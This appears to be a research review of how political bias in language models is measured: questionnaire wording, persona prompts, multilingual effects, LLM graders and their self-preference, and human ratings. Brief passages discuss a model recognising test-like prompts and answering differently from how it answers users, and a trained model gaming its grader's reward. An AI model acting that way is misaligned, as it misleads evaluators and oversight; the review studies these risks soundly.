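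Any long prompt might disturb a model's answers, so Bućan and colleagues also tested a control persona on DeepSeek v3.1. It was about as long as their most extreme personas but had no political content. It moved the model by 4 points, compared with an average of 38 for the four most extreme political personas. Nearly all of the movement therefore came from the politics in the prompt, although this check covered only one of the seven models.

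## How question wording and answer format move the result

A language model computes probabilities from the exact text it receives, so the verb in a question, the order of the options and the reply instructions can all affect its answer. Suppose a model has a 52% probability of agreeing with a statement. If a small rewording lowers this to 48%, a tester who records only the more likely answer will record "disagree" instead of "agree". Over a whole questionnaire, such changes can make the same model appear to hold different political views, even when nobody has given it a persona.

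### Forced choices and free answers

Much of the criticism of multiple-choice testing goes back to *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* by Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024). They ran their experiments in January 2024 on models that are now obsolete, so the figures don't describe current models. They used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people" and four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test places people on two scales from −10 to 10, one economic (left to right) and one social (libertarian to authoritarian).

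Ten of 12 earlier studies that gave this test to language models used prompts meant to force a choice. When Röttger and colleagues left out that instruction, five of their ten models never or almost never picked an option, and the model that picked one most often did so for only 76% of the statements. In most of the other replies, the models said they had no opinions, and in many they argued both sides. The researchers then tried more forceful prompts, up to a warning that the tester would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 mostly complied, GPT-4 hardly ever did, and Llama 2 stopped complying once the prompts included threats. Forced answers may therefore have little to do with what a model writes for users.

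Rewording the question also changed the scores. When the researchers asked Mistral 7B how it "perceives" the statements instead of asking for its "perspective", its economic score moved from −3.6 to −6.0 and its social score from −5.2 to −3.5. GPT-3.5's scores moved about as far between two other wordings. Both shifts were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's chart for 2020.

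The researchers also asked for free text, such as a blog post that took a clear stance on the statement. On about a third of the statements, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. Neither model switched the other way on any statement. Most of these changes moved the models toward right-wing and libertarian positions, but the one-way pattern suggests that the cause may not be political. The models may simply have tended to agree when choosing from a list, or to disagree when writing an essay. The political shift would then depend on how the questionnaire's creators had worded the statements.

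Röttger and colleagues recommend tests that resemble the intended use, extensive checks with different wordings, and claims limited to the setting tested.

### Three hundred versions of one questionnaire

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, September 2026) measured how much of a Political Compass score comes from the design of the test. It varied eight features of the prompt across eight open models, four sizes each of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.

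| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Language | 14 |
| Introductory text, such as a disclaimer, or none | 6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 5 |
| Question first or options first | 2 |
| Labels for the options (capitals, lower case, or numbers starting at one or zero) | 4 |
| Order of the options and labels | 4 |
| Length of the persona description | 2 |
| Wording of the persona | 5 |

These features allow 134,400 combinations. The researchers drew 300 with Latin hypercube sampling, a method that spreads a small sample across all the features. They drew a new 300 for each model with no persona and with each of five personas, at each of three levels of numerical precision. They varied the precision because many people run compressed versions of open models.

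Instead of recording a single answer, they read the probability the model gave to each of the four options and calculated the average score those probabilities imply. They could then split the uncertainty in two. If C is the score on one scale and s is one version of the test,

total variance = average over s of Var(C | s) + variance over s of E(C | s).

The first term measures how much the model's score varies when the prompt stays the same, and the second measures how much the expected score changes when the prompt changes. An analysis of variance divided the second term among the prompt features, leaving a remainder that no single feature explained. Each feature's effect is given as a standard deviation in compass points.

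Language was one of the largest influences, often shifting scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The wording of the instruction and the persona, the labels, and the order of the options also moved the scores, while numerical precision had the smallest effect on the larger models. Changing the language rarely moved a persona into another persona's part of the map, but 0.8 points is a large shift when the whole lean is small. Gemma 3 12B, for example, had an average economic score of −2.73 with no persona.

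Testers often set a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero so that repeated runs give the same answer. Debevc and colleagues found that this hides uncertainty instead of removing it. In the four largest models, total variation stayed roughly flat as the temperature fell, because the models became less indecisive but more sensitive to the prompt. Similarly, the model in the 52% example always answers "agree" at zero temperature, until a rewording makes it always answer "disagree".

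The order of the answer options can by itself make a model appear to hold a political position. In the standard order, a model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 0 on the economic scale and 4.36 on the social scale. It would appear clearly authoritarian even though its answers did not depend on the statements. Averaging over the four orders cancels this error and puts such a model at the centre.

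A score near zero may mean only that a model's answers don't depend on the questions. Gemma 3 1B scored near the centre, but its individual answers pointed in the libertarian-left direction exactly half the time, as random answers would. For Gemma 3 27B, the share was about 70%. Part of the apparent leftward drift in larger models comes from their ability to respond to the statements consistently.

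Personas moved the models unevenly. Gemma 3 12B scored 6.94 on economics when told to support laissez-faire and −7.42 when told to be a Marxist. But with a persona that combined left-wing economics with authoritarian social views, 74% of the models' economic answers moved left as requested, while only 48% of their social answers moved in the authoritarian direction, no better than chance. These percentages exclude the 1B model. The models almost never refused to answer. Gemma 3 27B, playing the combined persona, rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality. An authoritarian socialist could reasonably give that answer, so the questionnaire may partly explain why the social answers didn't move as requested.

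The centrist persona mostly made answers milder. Gemma 3 27B chose a "strongly" option for 21% of economic statements, down from 61% with no persona. The share of its answers that leaned left fell only from 71% to 64%. A tester who checked only the average score would have concluded that the model had moved toward the centre.

In a smaller English-language experiment, the models wrote a free answer before choosing an option. Qwen's reasoning mode made social scores vary less across prompts but moved economic scores an average of 0.33 points to the left, so the narrower spread didn't mean a more precise estimate of the same position. The reasoning and non-reasoning modes also used different temperature and length settings, so reasoning may not be the only cause of these changes.

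The researchers then tested whether the personas affected practical work. In hate-speech detection, changing the persona shifted the predicted probability of hate much less than the questionnaire results would suggest, and the group under discussion mattered more. Without a persona, the average AUC across the eight models ranged from 0.57 for hate speech against women to 0.69 for hate speech against LGBTQ+ people. On a second task, deciding whether a debate topic was positive or negative toward its target, partisan personas lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points and the centrist persona by about 3. That task had only 30 topics, so the differences between partisan personas mean little. A political instruction can make a model worse at a task, but a compass score doesn't predict how much worse or on which cases.

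### Prompts built from real requests

Hardly anyone asks a chatbot to complete a political questionnaire, so Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026), in *IssueBench*, started from 1.77 million opening prompts from real conversations. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing requests, such as "write a blog about", and kept the users' spelling mistakes. They put every issue into every template in three forms, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". This produced 2.49 million prompts, and they used a sample based on 1,000 templates. Another model rated each reply on a five-point scale from wholly positive to wholly negative.

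One study tested ten models in 2024 and 2025. With neutral phrasing, each model took one stance, often a neutral one, in at least half of its replies on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o mini was consistently neutral on 69 issues, positive on 67 and negative on 44. Few people would object to its negative texts about domestic violence, but it also wrote consistently in favour of gender-inclusive language, which Americans disagree about.

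Models usually wrote one-sided texts when asked. GPT-4o mini mostly complied on 167 issues when asked for positive texts and on 197 when asked for negative ones. The least compliant models did so on about 58% of issues. Across models, a wholly negative text was harder to get on issues where the default stance was more positive, so a strong default lean can limit how far a prompt shifts the stance.

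Röttger and colleagues compared the models with American visitors to a voting website, iSideWith, on 20 issues. On a scale from −1 (everyone opposed) to 1 (everyone in favour), the models were on average 0.27 away from Democrats and 0.77 away from Republicans, and they were closer to Democrats on 17 issues. Sometimes they went further than either party. On the death penalty, for example, Democrats were almost evenly split, at −0.04, while the models scored about −0.5. This gap may not be amplification, because it compares the share of people who vote one way with the share of texts that lean one way. Someone who votes against the death penalty might still write a balanced essay about it. The website's visitors also chose to take part, and Röttger and colleagues warn that the 20 issues may not represent American politics.

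Even templates taken from real requests may distort the result. The phrase that names the issue in a template must fit grammatically into many sentences, and Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, argues that such phrases are rarely neutral. He compared real prompts from chat logs, templated prompts, and prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote after seeing real examples. The prompts covered immigration, climate change, AI adoption and three international conflicts, and included requests for writing, information and opinions.

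Three people and three language models ranked 120 sets of prompts, each containing one real prompt, one from Claude and one templated, by how likely a real person was to have typed them. People ranked the real prompt first in 39% of cases, Claude's in 36% and the templated one in 25%. The models' figures were 40%, 45% and 16%, so they ranked the templated prompt first less often than people did.

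Chalkidis then gave 2,700 templated prompts and 2,700 of Claude's to two models released in 2026, GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.3. On a scale from −2 to 2, GPT-5.4 mini's replies to neutral prompts averaged 0.48 from the midpoint with templates and 0.07 with Claude's prompts. The difference was largest on climate change and the war in Ukraine. When asked for information about climate change, the model scored −1.63 (toward urgent action) with templates and −0.39 with Claude's prompts. The templates asked about "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which assumes a response is needed. Grok 4.3 showed a similar pattern. The two methods also gave different results with prompts that took a side, but the differences had no consistent direction.

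This is good evidence that a supposedly neutral template can lead the model. It is harder to say whether 0.07 is closer to the truth than 0.48. There were too few real prompts to measure the models' lean, so Claude's prompts stand in for them because they look realistic. Some of Claude's prompts may also have pushed the replies toward balance. One asked what a fair solution would look like "that both Israelis and Palestinians could actually accept", which calls for a balanced answer. IssueBench worded its issues differently, so its results could be less distorted than these, or not distorted at all on some issues.

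### When a question looks like a test

Because models are good at spotting templates, they might recognise a question as part of a test and answer it differently from how they would answer a user. Chalkidis calls this sandbagging, though the term more often means deliberately underperforming on a test of ability. A model that appears neutral in a political test could therefore still be partisan when people use it.

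Chalkidis measured whether models could recognise prompts that looked like tests, but not whether this recognition changed their answers. The three ranking models compared the prompts side by side, with instructions to judge how real they looked. GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.3 were not asked whether they were taking a test. The templates' wording could explain the whole difference in lean. If the models had been trying to appear neutral on prompts that looked like tests, the templates should have produced less lean, but they produced more.

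There is a little evidence that explicitly telling a model it is taking a political test affects its answers. When Debevc and colleagues did this at the start of the prompt, most runs moved slightly closer to the centre, although some moved away from it. Telling a model that it is being tested is different from the model working it out for itself, so a better experiment would keep the political content fixed and vary only the signs of a test, such as lettered options or a numbered list of statements, then compare the replies with those to ordinary requests.

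### Votes, essays and other languages

Parliamentary votes avoid some of these problems because the questions are real decisions and the parties' answers are on record. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, collected 2,701 Dutch motions, 10,584 Norwegian ones and 2,480 Spanish ones. They removed the motions' persuasive preambles and asked models to vote for or against each proposal or, in the Spanish test, to abstain. The models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with conservative and far-right ones. Rewording the prompt in the Dutch and Norwegian tests changed some individual votes, mostly in smaller models, but not the overall pattern.

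The researchers also repeated each vote with a party's name attached to the motion. If a model supports 60% of motions with no party named and 45% when a given party appears to have proposed them, its bias toward that party is −15 points. Right-wing parties received the clearest and most consistent negative scores. This result is more convincing than the agreement scores because the text of the motion stays the same.

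The votes are still forced choices. A model that tends to say "for" will agree most with the parties that support the most motions, so the agreement scores need to be compared with those of a model that always votes "for". Parties also vote with coalitions and tactics in mind, so a model that matches a party's votes doesn't necessarily match its views. The models tested, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, are old and mostly small.

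Another approach is to score essays that the model writes. *PRISM* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2024) proposed this partly because models asked directly often pick an option only after several attempts and changes of prompt. *POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025) had 27 models write essays on the 62 Political Compass statements, both without a role and in eight extreme political roles. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the essays and agreed with human ratings on 90% of a sample of 248, though how far to trust model graders is a separate problem.

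This method measures the range of positions a model will express as well as its default. Gemini 2.0 Flash covered 67% of the political map and DeepSeek-R1 about 1%. GPT-5 mini had a strongly left-libertarian default but covered 62%, so a strong lean didn't prevent it from arguing other positions. A small range may reflect refusals or failed role-play as much as politics. Claude 2.1 covered only 0.3% of the map, and its default scores were the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, 0.4 on economics and 2.4 on the social scale. These identical scores look more like what the method gives essays without a stance than a sign that both models are mildly authoritarian.

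The language of the prompt can affect replies on some subjects much more than the Political Compass results suggest. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) took 30 issues about China from American news and 30 about the US from Chinese news, then put them into 100 IssueBench templates in English and Chinese. The table shows the percentage of replies that were mostly or wholly positive or negative on the China-related issues.

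| Model | Positive, English | Positive, Chinese | Negative, English | Negative, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 11 | 31 | 33 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12 | 22 | 40 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 | 38 | 34 | 15 |
| Qwen 3 | 13 | 39 | 27 | 11 |

All four models, including the two American ones, wrote more favourably in Chinese. Across all 60 issues, the language of the prompt made slightly more difference than the developer's country, although the country tended to matter more on US-related issues. With only two models from each country, differences between the four companies could easily be mistaken for differences between the two countries.

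Lim and Röttger also conclude that Chinese prompts make models more critical of the US. Their overall figures support this for DeepSeek and Qwen, whose negative replies on US-related issues rose from about 19% to 30%, but not for GPT-4o mini and Llama, whose negative replies fell slightly. Some of the US-related issues, such as giant pandas in diplomacy, aren't about American conduct, so a positive reply isn't necessarily a favourable view of the US.

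An English-only test can miss a large shift in a model's answers on subjects that Chinese and English texts treat very differently. Debevc and colleagues found smaller shifts, probably because most Political Compass statements are about general subjects, such as markets or punishment. Anyone who plans to use a model in several languages needs to test it in each one, on issues that matter to its speakers.

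### Reporting a lean with its uncertainty

A sound report gives results for many wordings, because a result from a single prompt can't show how much the wording affected the score. It also gives an interval and states what the interval covers. Suppose 300 versions of a test give an average economic score of −2.7, with a standard deviation of 1.5 between versions. The standard error of the average is 1.5/√300, or about 0.09, so the 95% interval for the average is roughly −2.9 to −2.5. But a tester who used only one of those versions could expect a score anywhere from −5.6 to 0.2. The narrow interval is useful for comparing two models that took the same 300 versions, while the wide one shows that an old study that used one prompt supports only weak conclusions.

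The report should also give the share of variance due to the test's design. For example, a standard deviation of 1.5 between versions is a variance of 2.25. If variation in the model's answers within a version adds 1.75, the total variance is 4, and the design accounts for 56% of it. If language alone has a standard deviation of 0.8, it accounts for 16% (0.64/4). These shares depend on which versions the tester chose, just as the share due to personas depends on how extreme the personas are, so the report needs to list the versions.

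Adding more wordings doesn't correct a flaw they all share. IssueBench puts one neutral phrase for each issue into 1,000 templates. If that phrase leads the model, the extra templates only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. A tester should therefore write several neutral phrases for each issue, including some written by people who disagree about it, and report how much the score changes between them.

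## What goes wrong when a language model does the grading

Free-text replies, unlike lettered options, need a grader. A single run of the test in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) produces 2,700 replies per model, too many for people to read after every update. Testers therefore often use a language model as the grader, and any bias or misunderstanding in that model can affect every score.

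A grader receives the user's request, the model's reply and a rubric, which lists what to look for and defines each mark. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) reprints a rubric based on Anthropic's. The grader sees two conversations, with requests from opposite sides of an issue. It picks A if the model was more willing to help the first side, B if it was more willing to help the second, and C if it treated both alike. Declining both requests counts as C.

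Testers can record the grader's letter or the probability it gives to each letter. If the grader gives C a probability of 60%, a tester who records the letter passes the pair, while a tester who requires at least 70% fails it. The same grader and rubric can therefore produce different results.

Averaging the marks also loses information. Anthropic counts every pair equally, so a topic that few voters care about matters as much as one that decides elections. The average also doesn't show which side the failures favour. A model that fails ten pairs out of 100, all in the left's favour, gets the same 90% as one that fails five each way. When Amayuelas and colleagues tested 11 models in 16 languages, the failures were lopsided. Their grader rated 13.4% of pairs as more helpful to the side supporting a position, such as environmental policies, and only 1.2% as more helpful to the side opposing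 it.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests

Anthropic's 1,350 pairs of prompts cover 150 topics, mostly from American politics, and nine kinds of task, such as writing a persuasive essay or telling a funny story. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies. It counted a pair as even-handed if both sides got help of similar depth, with similarly strong evidence. It also recorded how often replies acknowledged opposing views and how often the model being tested refused.

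Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 Maverick on 66%. Anthropic treats the top four as about equal, which is sensible because sampling error alone is roughly one point either way. The ranking also depends partly on the setup, because the Claude models ran with a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) that told them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. How often a model acknowledged opposing views was a poor guide to its even-handedness. Llama 4 did so in 31% of replies and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, although their even-handedness scores were 28 points apart.

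Developers have since replaced all six models, but Anthropic still runs the test with Claude as the grader and publishes the results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 4.7% and an even-handedness score within about a point of the scores of two earlier models. A small change in how the test handled unusual output formats had shifted the earlier models' scores, so figures from different cards aren't strictly comparable. In September 2026, Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. It attributed the gain to fairer handling of requests for persuasion and for humorous political stories.

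OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that scores single replies instead of pairs. The test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has a neutral question, a mildly liberal one, a mildly conservative one and an emotionally charged question from each side. GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, graded the replies from 0 (no bias) to 1 using five axes.

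| Axis | What counts as bias |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's political view, beyond disagreeing about facts |
| User escalation | Echoing and strengthening the slant of the user's question |
| Personal political expression | Presenting political opinions as the model's own |
| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one legitimate view over others when the user hasn't asked for one side |
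| Political refusals | Declining a political question without a valid reason |

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier models, whose worst-case scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. The reference answers that OpenAI created to illustrate objectivity did not score zero either, so a model's score means little without the reference score for comparison. OpenAI also used those answers to check the grader while refining the rubric. If the answers are biased, the rubric may have become biased in the same way.

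Charged liberal prompts made the models less objective than charged conservative ones did. The difference could come from the models, or the liberal prompts may have been more provocative. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one reply in 1,000 is political, 0.01% of all replies would be 10% of the political ones.

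### A model that grades its own family

OpenAI tested its own models with its own grader, and Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude's competitors. A model may favour answers from its own family, even if it doesn't recognise them. Anthropic has trained Claude since early 2024 on traits such as discussing politics objectively, so Claude may grade other models by the idea of balance it was trained to follow.

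Anthropic responded by having other models grade a subsample. Claude Sonnet 4.5's even-handedness grades agreed with GPT-5's on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1's on 94%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. Across the tested models, the even-handedness scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 correlated at 0.86.

The 92% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the six models' average score was about 90%. Two graders that each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). Correcting for chance agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.56. Kappa was even lower, at 0.28, between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, two of the graders that Amayuelas and colleagues compared, although the published pass rates imply that the two agreed on about 88% of pairs.

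Claude and GPT-5 differed most as graders on Llama 4. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, which covers the check on 250 prompts, attributes the gap to how the two models applied the rubric. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, such as a reply saying only that the issue was complex and people disagreed. It also passed some pairs in which both sides got help but one side's case was much better argued. Claude failed both kinds of pair. Anthropic used Claude's probabilities but had only GPT-5's written answers, so it could not set the same threshold for both. Still, Claude's stricter reading fits a rubric that covers quality as well as willingness to help.

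Amayuelas and colleagues found a similar disagreement between newer models. GPT-5.4-mini passed 97.2% of 2,419 pairs, while Gemini 3 Flash passed 85.9%. In 258 pairs, Gemini rated the supporting side as getting more help, while GPT-5.4-mini rated the treatment as equal. The researchers reviewed 12 of these disagreements by hand and agreed with Gemini in 11. In some, the model being tested had listed the arguments it was asked for and then rebutted each one. The researchers' check was small, but together with Anthropic's findings it suggests that OpenAI's models tend to count any substantial reply as help. Changing the grader moved the overall result by 11 points, far more than the gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

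The same study measured how graders treated their own answers. Command A, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, rated its own replies 12.9 points more even-handed than the other two graders rated the same replies. For Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini, the difference was under half a point. A grader may be generous to everyone, however, so a fair measure subtracts its general leniency:

self-preference = (own score − others' score, on its own replies) − (the same difference on other models' replies).

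The published pass rates imply that Command A was at most about six points more lenient than the other two graders overall, so general leniency probably doesn't explain the whole 12.9 points. However, leniency raises a model's score more when the model makes more mistakes. Gemini's result is reassuring about its own score, but the other graders also passed nearly all its replies, so the result is little evidence of how Gemini would grade its own bad answers. Command A's refusal scores also correlated negatively with those of both other graders, apparently because it used the scale backwards.

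Hiding the names of the tested models does little to stop graders from favouring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every grader ranked its own answer higher than outside graders did. Revealing which model had written each answer changed this effect by only about 8%, and removing the rubric did not weaken it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which graders also favoured models that behave like them, so a grader from another company isn't necessarily independent. The paper also notes that some apparent favouritism may reflect real differences in quality.

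### Graders that agree and are wrong

Testers could try to cancel out political bias by using several graders with different leanings. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) did this with Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In early experiments, Grok had been the furthest right, GPT the furthest left and Claude relatively centrist. Eight models, including two of the graders, Grok 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, played through 20 political scenarios. The graders scored the replies from 0 to 20 on each of ten traits, five counted as left-wing and five as right-wing. The weighted total ran from −100 (right) to 100 (left).

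The graders agreed closely, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91. But Khetan and Khetan had them score three control answers of known slant. The left-leaning answer averaged 50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3, and the balanced one 15.5 instead of 0.

The rubric may explain most of this. It counts "nuanced pragmatism" as left-wing and "moral certainty" as right-wing, so a balanced answer will tend to score as left-wing whatever it is about. Suppose that it gets 18 for nuance, 4 for certainty and 10 for everything else. Khetan and Khetan convert the scores to a scale from −10 to 10 before weighting them, so the total is

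(8 × 0.875) + (−6 × −1) = 13.

Three graders could apply this rubric correctly, agree perfectly and still place a balanced answer on the left.

The choice of centre changes what the results mean. The table compares three models' published scores with two other possible centres: the balanced control answer and the midpoint between the slanted answers.

| Model | Published score | Relative to the balanced answer | Relative to the midpoint of the slanted answers |
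|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 38.6 | 23.1 | 44.7 |
| Claude | 24.8 | 9.3 | 30.9 |
| Grok | −7.8 | −23.3 | −1.7 |

Grok is as far right of the balanced answer as Llama is left of it, but Grok is almost exactly at the midpoint. Neither point is a reliable centre, because there is only one control answer of each kind.

Graders can also agree because they miss the same problems. Suppose that careful readers would find 20 out of 100 pairs uneven. One grader flags six of them, and another flags five of those six. The graders agree on 99 pairs, a kappa of about 0.90, and rate 94% and 95% of pairs as even-handed, when the true figure is 80%. Adding a third grader that missed the same pairs would make the result look more reliable without making it more accurate. Silver labels can hide shared mistakes in the same way.

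### Author labels and spelling mistakes

A grader's verdict can change even when the meaning of the text stays the same. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models, all now out of date, write statements on 24 controversial topics and then assess them. According to the University of Zurich's summary of the study, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the models made 192,000 assessments and agreed more than 90% of the time when the prompt gave no source.

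When the prompt attributed the same text to a person from China, all four models agreed with it less, including the one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On topics such as Taiwan's sovereignty, the DeepSeek model's agreement fell by up to 75%, apparently because the text conflicted with the views it associated with a Chinese author. Most of the models also gave slightly lower scores to texts attributed to another AI.

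In tests of viewpoint matching, the grader may receive the persona prompt along with the reply, which could seriously bias its scores. If the prompt specifies a conservative persona, the grader may score the reply partly on how typical it seems for a conservative, and so favor a stereotype over an accurate but less typical answer. The university recommends running the assessment twice, with and without the source.

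Spelling mistakes can have a similar effect on weaker graders. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on 3,822 replies to questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two tired workers lacked stamina. The graders decided whether each reply pointed to one person, the other or neither. The researchers then gave each word a 30% chance of containing a typo and compared the new verdicts with the old ones.

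| Grader | Neutral verdicts that became biased | Biased verdicts that became neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

The difference for GPT-5.4 could easily be due to chance, so testers can largely avoid this problem by choosing a stronger grader. The study was about social stereotypes, not politics, and the researchers did not check whether the new verdicts followed the stereotype. But the result matters when a small model is used to compare real forum comments with simulated ones, because people make more typos than models do. The grader could rate the human comments as more slanted even if both sets were equally partisan.

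### Checking the grader

Control answers are an easy way to find errors before a test begins. They need to include borderline cases that graders disagree about, as well as openly left-wing and right-wing answers. A reply that says only that an issue is complicated, or one that argues for a position and then rebuts it, would have revealed the difference between Claude and GPT-5 before it affected Llama 4's score. Testers should write several controls per topic and ask people on the left and right to confirm each control's slant.

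*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) combined several other checks. It used 61 scenarios in which one country breaks international law against another, then swapped the countries and kept everything else the same. Seven open models classified the act, rated its severity and argued for each side. Claude Opus 4.5 compared each model's replies to the two versions on wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and blame, giving up to three points for each difference. None of the tested models came from Anthropic, so Claude did not grade models from its own family.

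Two long replies always differ somewhat, so the researchers also measured a baseline using invented countries and real pairs without recent conflicts, such as France and Germany. On countries in conflict or political tension, Qwen3.5 122B scored 4.96 out of 15 and GPT-OSS 20B scored 4.53, which makes them look about equally biased. On the baseline, they scored 2.85 and 3.75. Conflict or tension added 2.11 points for Qwen but only 0.78 for GPT-OSS, whose replies were inconsistent regardless of the countries involved.

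The baseline doesn't distinguish fairness from refusal. GPT-OSS 120B had the lowest score on countries in conflict or tension, partly because it often refused both versions of a scenario. Qwen3.5 122B rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of these pairs. When the researchers excluded all pairs with a rejected premise, its score fell from 4.96 to 3.27. Tests therefore need separate figures for refusals and rejected premises.

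Graders can favour whichever reply they read first, so Abboud and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the scores. They also hid the countries' names from Claude in a subset of pairs, which hardly changed its scores. Hiding identities is harder in domestic politics, since an essay against gun control reveals its side without naming a party.

The researchers then regraded the replies with GLM-4.7, a model from another developer. Its scores were 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than Claude's on countries in conflict or tension. But the two graders ranked the seven models almost identically, and their scores led to the same conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons. Comparisons between models are therefore more trustworthy here than any one model's score.

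Two people also scored 50 pairs without seeing the graders' marks. On the half chosen at random, agreement (kappa) was 0.81 between the two people and 0.69 between Claude and the people. On all 50, which included pairs chosen for maximal disagreement, it fell to 0.75 and 0.50. A grader that does well on typical replies may still need human help with the hard ones.

A grader can agree with people in general and still be unfair to one party. Suppose a grader agrees with Democratic readers on 90% of pairs and with Republican readers on 70%. With equal numbers of each, its overall agreement is 80%, but its judgments of fairness are much closer to the Democrats'. Testers should use readers from each party and report agreement with each separately.

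### When the grade becomes a training target

When developers use a grade as a training reward, the trained model may learn tricks that raise its score without making it fairer. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They compared replies to matched requests, such as requests to criticise socialism and capitalism, and used two scores.

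Their Sentiment Consistency score measures whether the two replies use similar rhetoric and framing. A model trained on that alone could get high marks by hedging about everything. Their Helpfulness Consistency score measures how fully each reply does what the user asked. A model trained on that alone could get high marks by writing propaganda for whoever requests it. The researchers therefore trained on both goals. On prompts meant to teach balance, they used

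reward = balance × helpfulness.

A perfectly balanced reply that tells the user nothing gets zero reward. If the researchers had added the two parts of the reward instead, that reply would still have earned some.

Qwen3 14B was trained on about 1,000 prompts with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader, then tested with GPT-5.5 as the grader. Changing the grader made it less likely that Qwen would score well just by learning Gemini's preferences. Qwen's Sentiment Consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its Helpfulness Consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the other models tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. On Anthropic's paired prompts, which use different templates, Qwen's even-handedness rose from 82% to 98%.

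The training also made Qwen's choices between outcomes weigh the lives of different racial groups more equally. That test uses Qwen's choices rather than a grader's ratings of its writing, so the training did more than raise Qwen's scores from a grader.

Prompting alone was less successful. Anthropic's published instructions for even-handedness made Claude's replies more balanced but less helpful. The average of the two scores barely changed, although a developer who measured only balance would have reported an improvement.

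Helpfulness Consistency is the average helpfulness of all replies and, despite its name, doesn't compare the two sides. A model that is fully helpful to one side and half helpful to the other scores 75%, the same as a model that is 75% helpful to both. The 95.1% score leaves little room for unequal help, but lower scores could hide a large gap.

The definition of balance is a more serious weakness. For each topic, Gemini wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, and the training grader gave the highest balance score to replies midway between them. On a scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right), if the left-leaning answer is at −8 and the right-leaning one is at 4, the midpoint is −2. Training would then pull the model to the left of centre, and the grader would give the result the highest balance score.

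Phan and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They compared example answers from several models before choosing Gemini's, but they have not tried examples that people wrote and labelled. Using a different grader, GPT-5.5, for the final test doesn't fully solve the problem, because GPT-5.5 worked from the same list of 38 manipulation techniques that Gemini had used in training. Both graders could overlook a technique that the list leaves out.

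## What people on opposing sides say when they do the grading

A model grader can count arguments and compare tone, but it can't show whether conservatives and liberals consider a reply fair. Three research teams have therefore asked members of the public to grade replies. One team asked which way a reply leans, another whether people approve of it, and the third whether people see their own view represented in it.

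### Which way an answer leans

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 questions about contested American issues, such as the death penalty and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies. They then showed pairs of unlabelled answers to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 evaluations, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

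*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people judged nearly all the models' answers to be left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven companies. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, which people rated close to neutral. The agreement between the parties makes the result more convincing, because if raters saw bias only against their own side, Democrats would have found the same answers slanted to the right.

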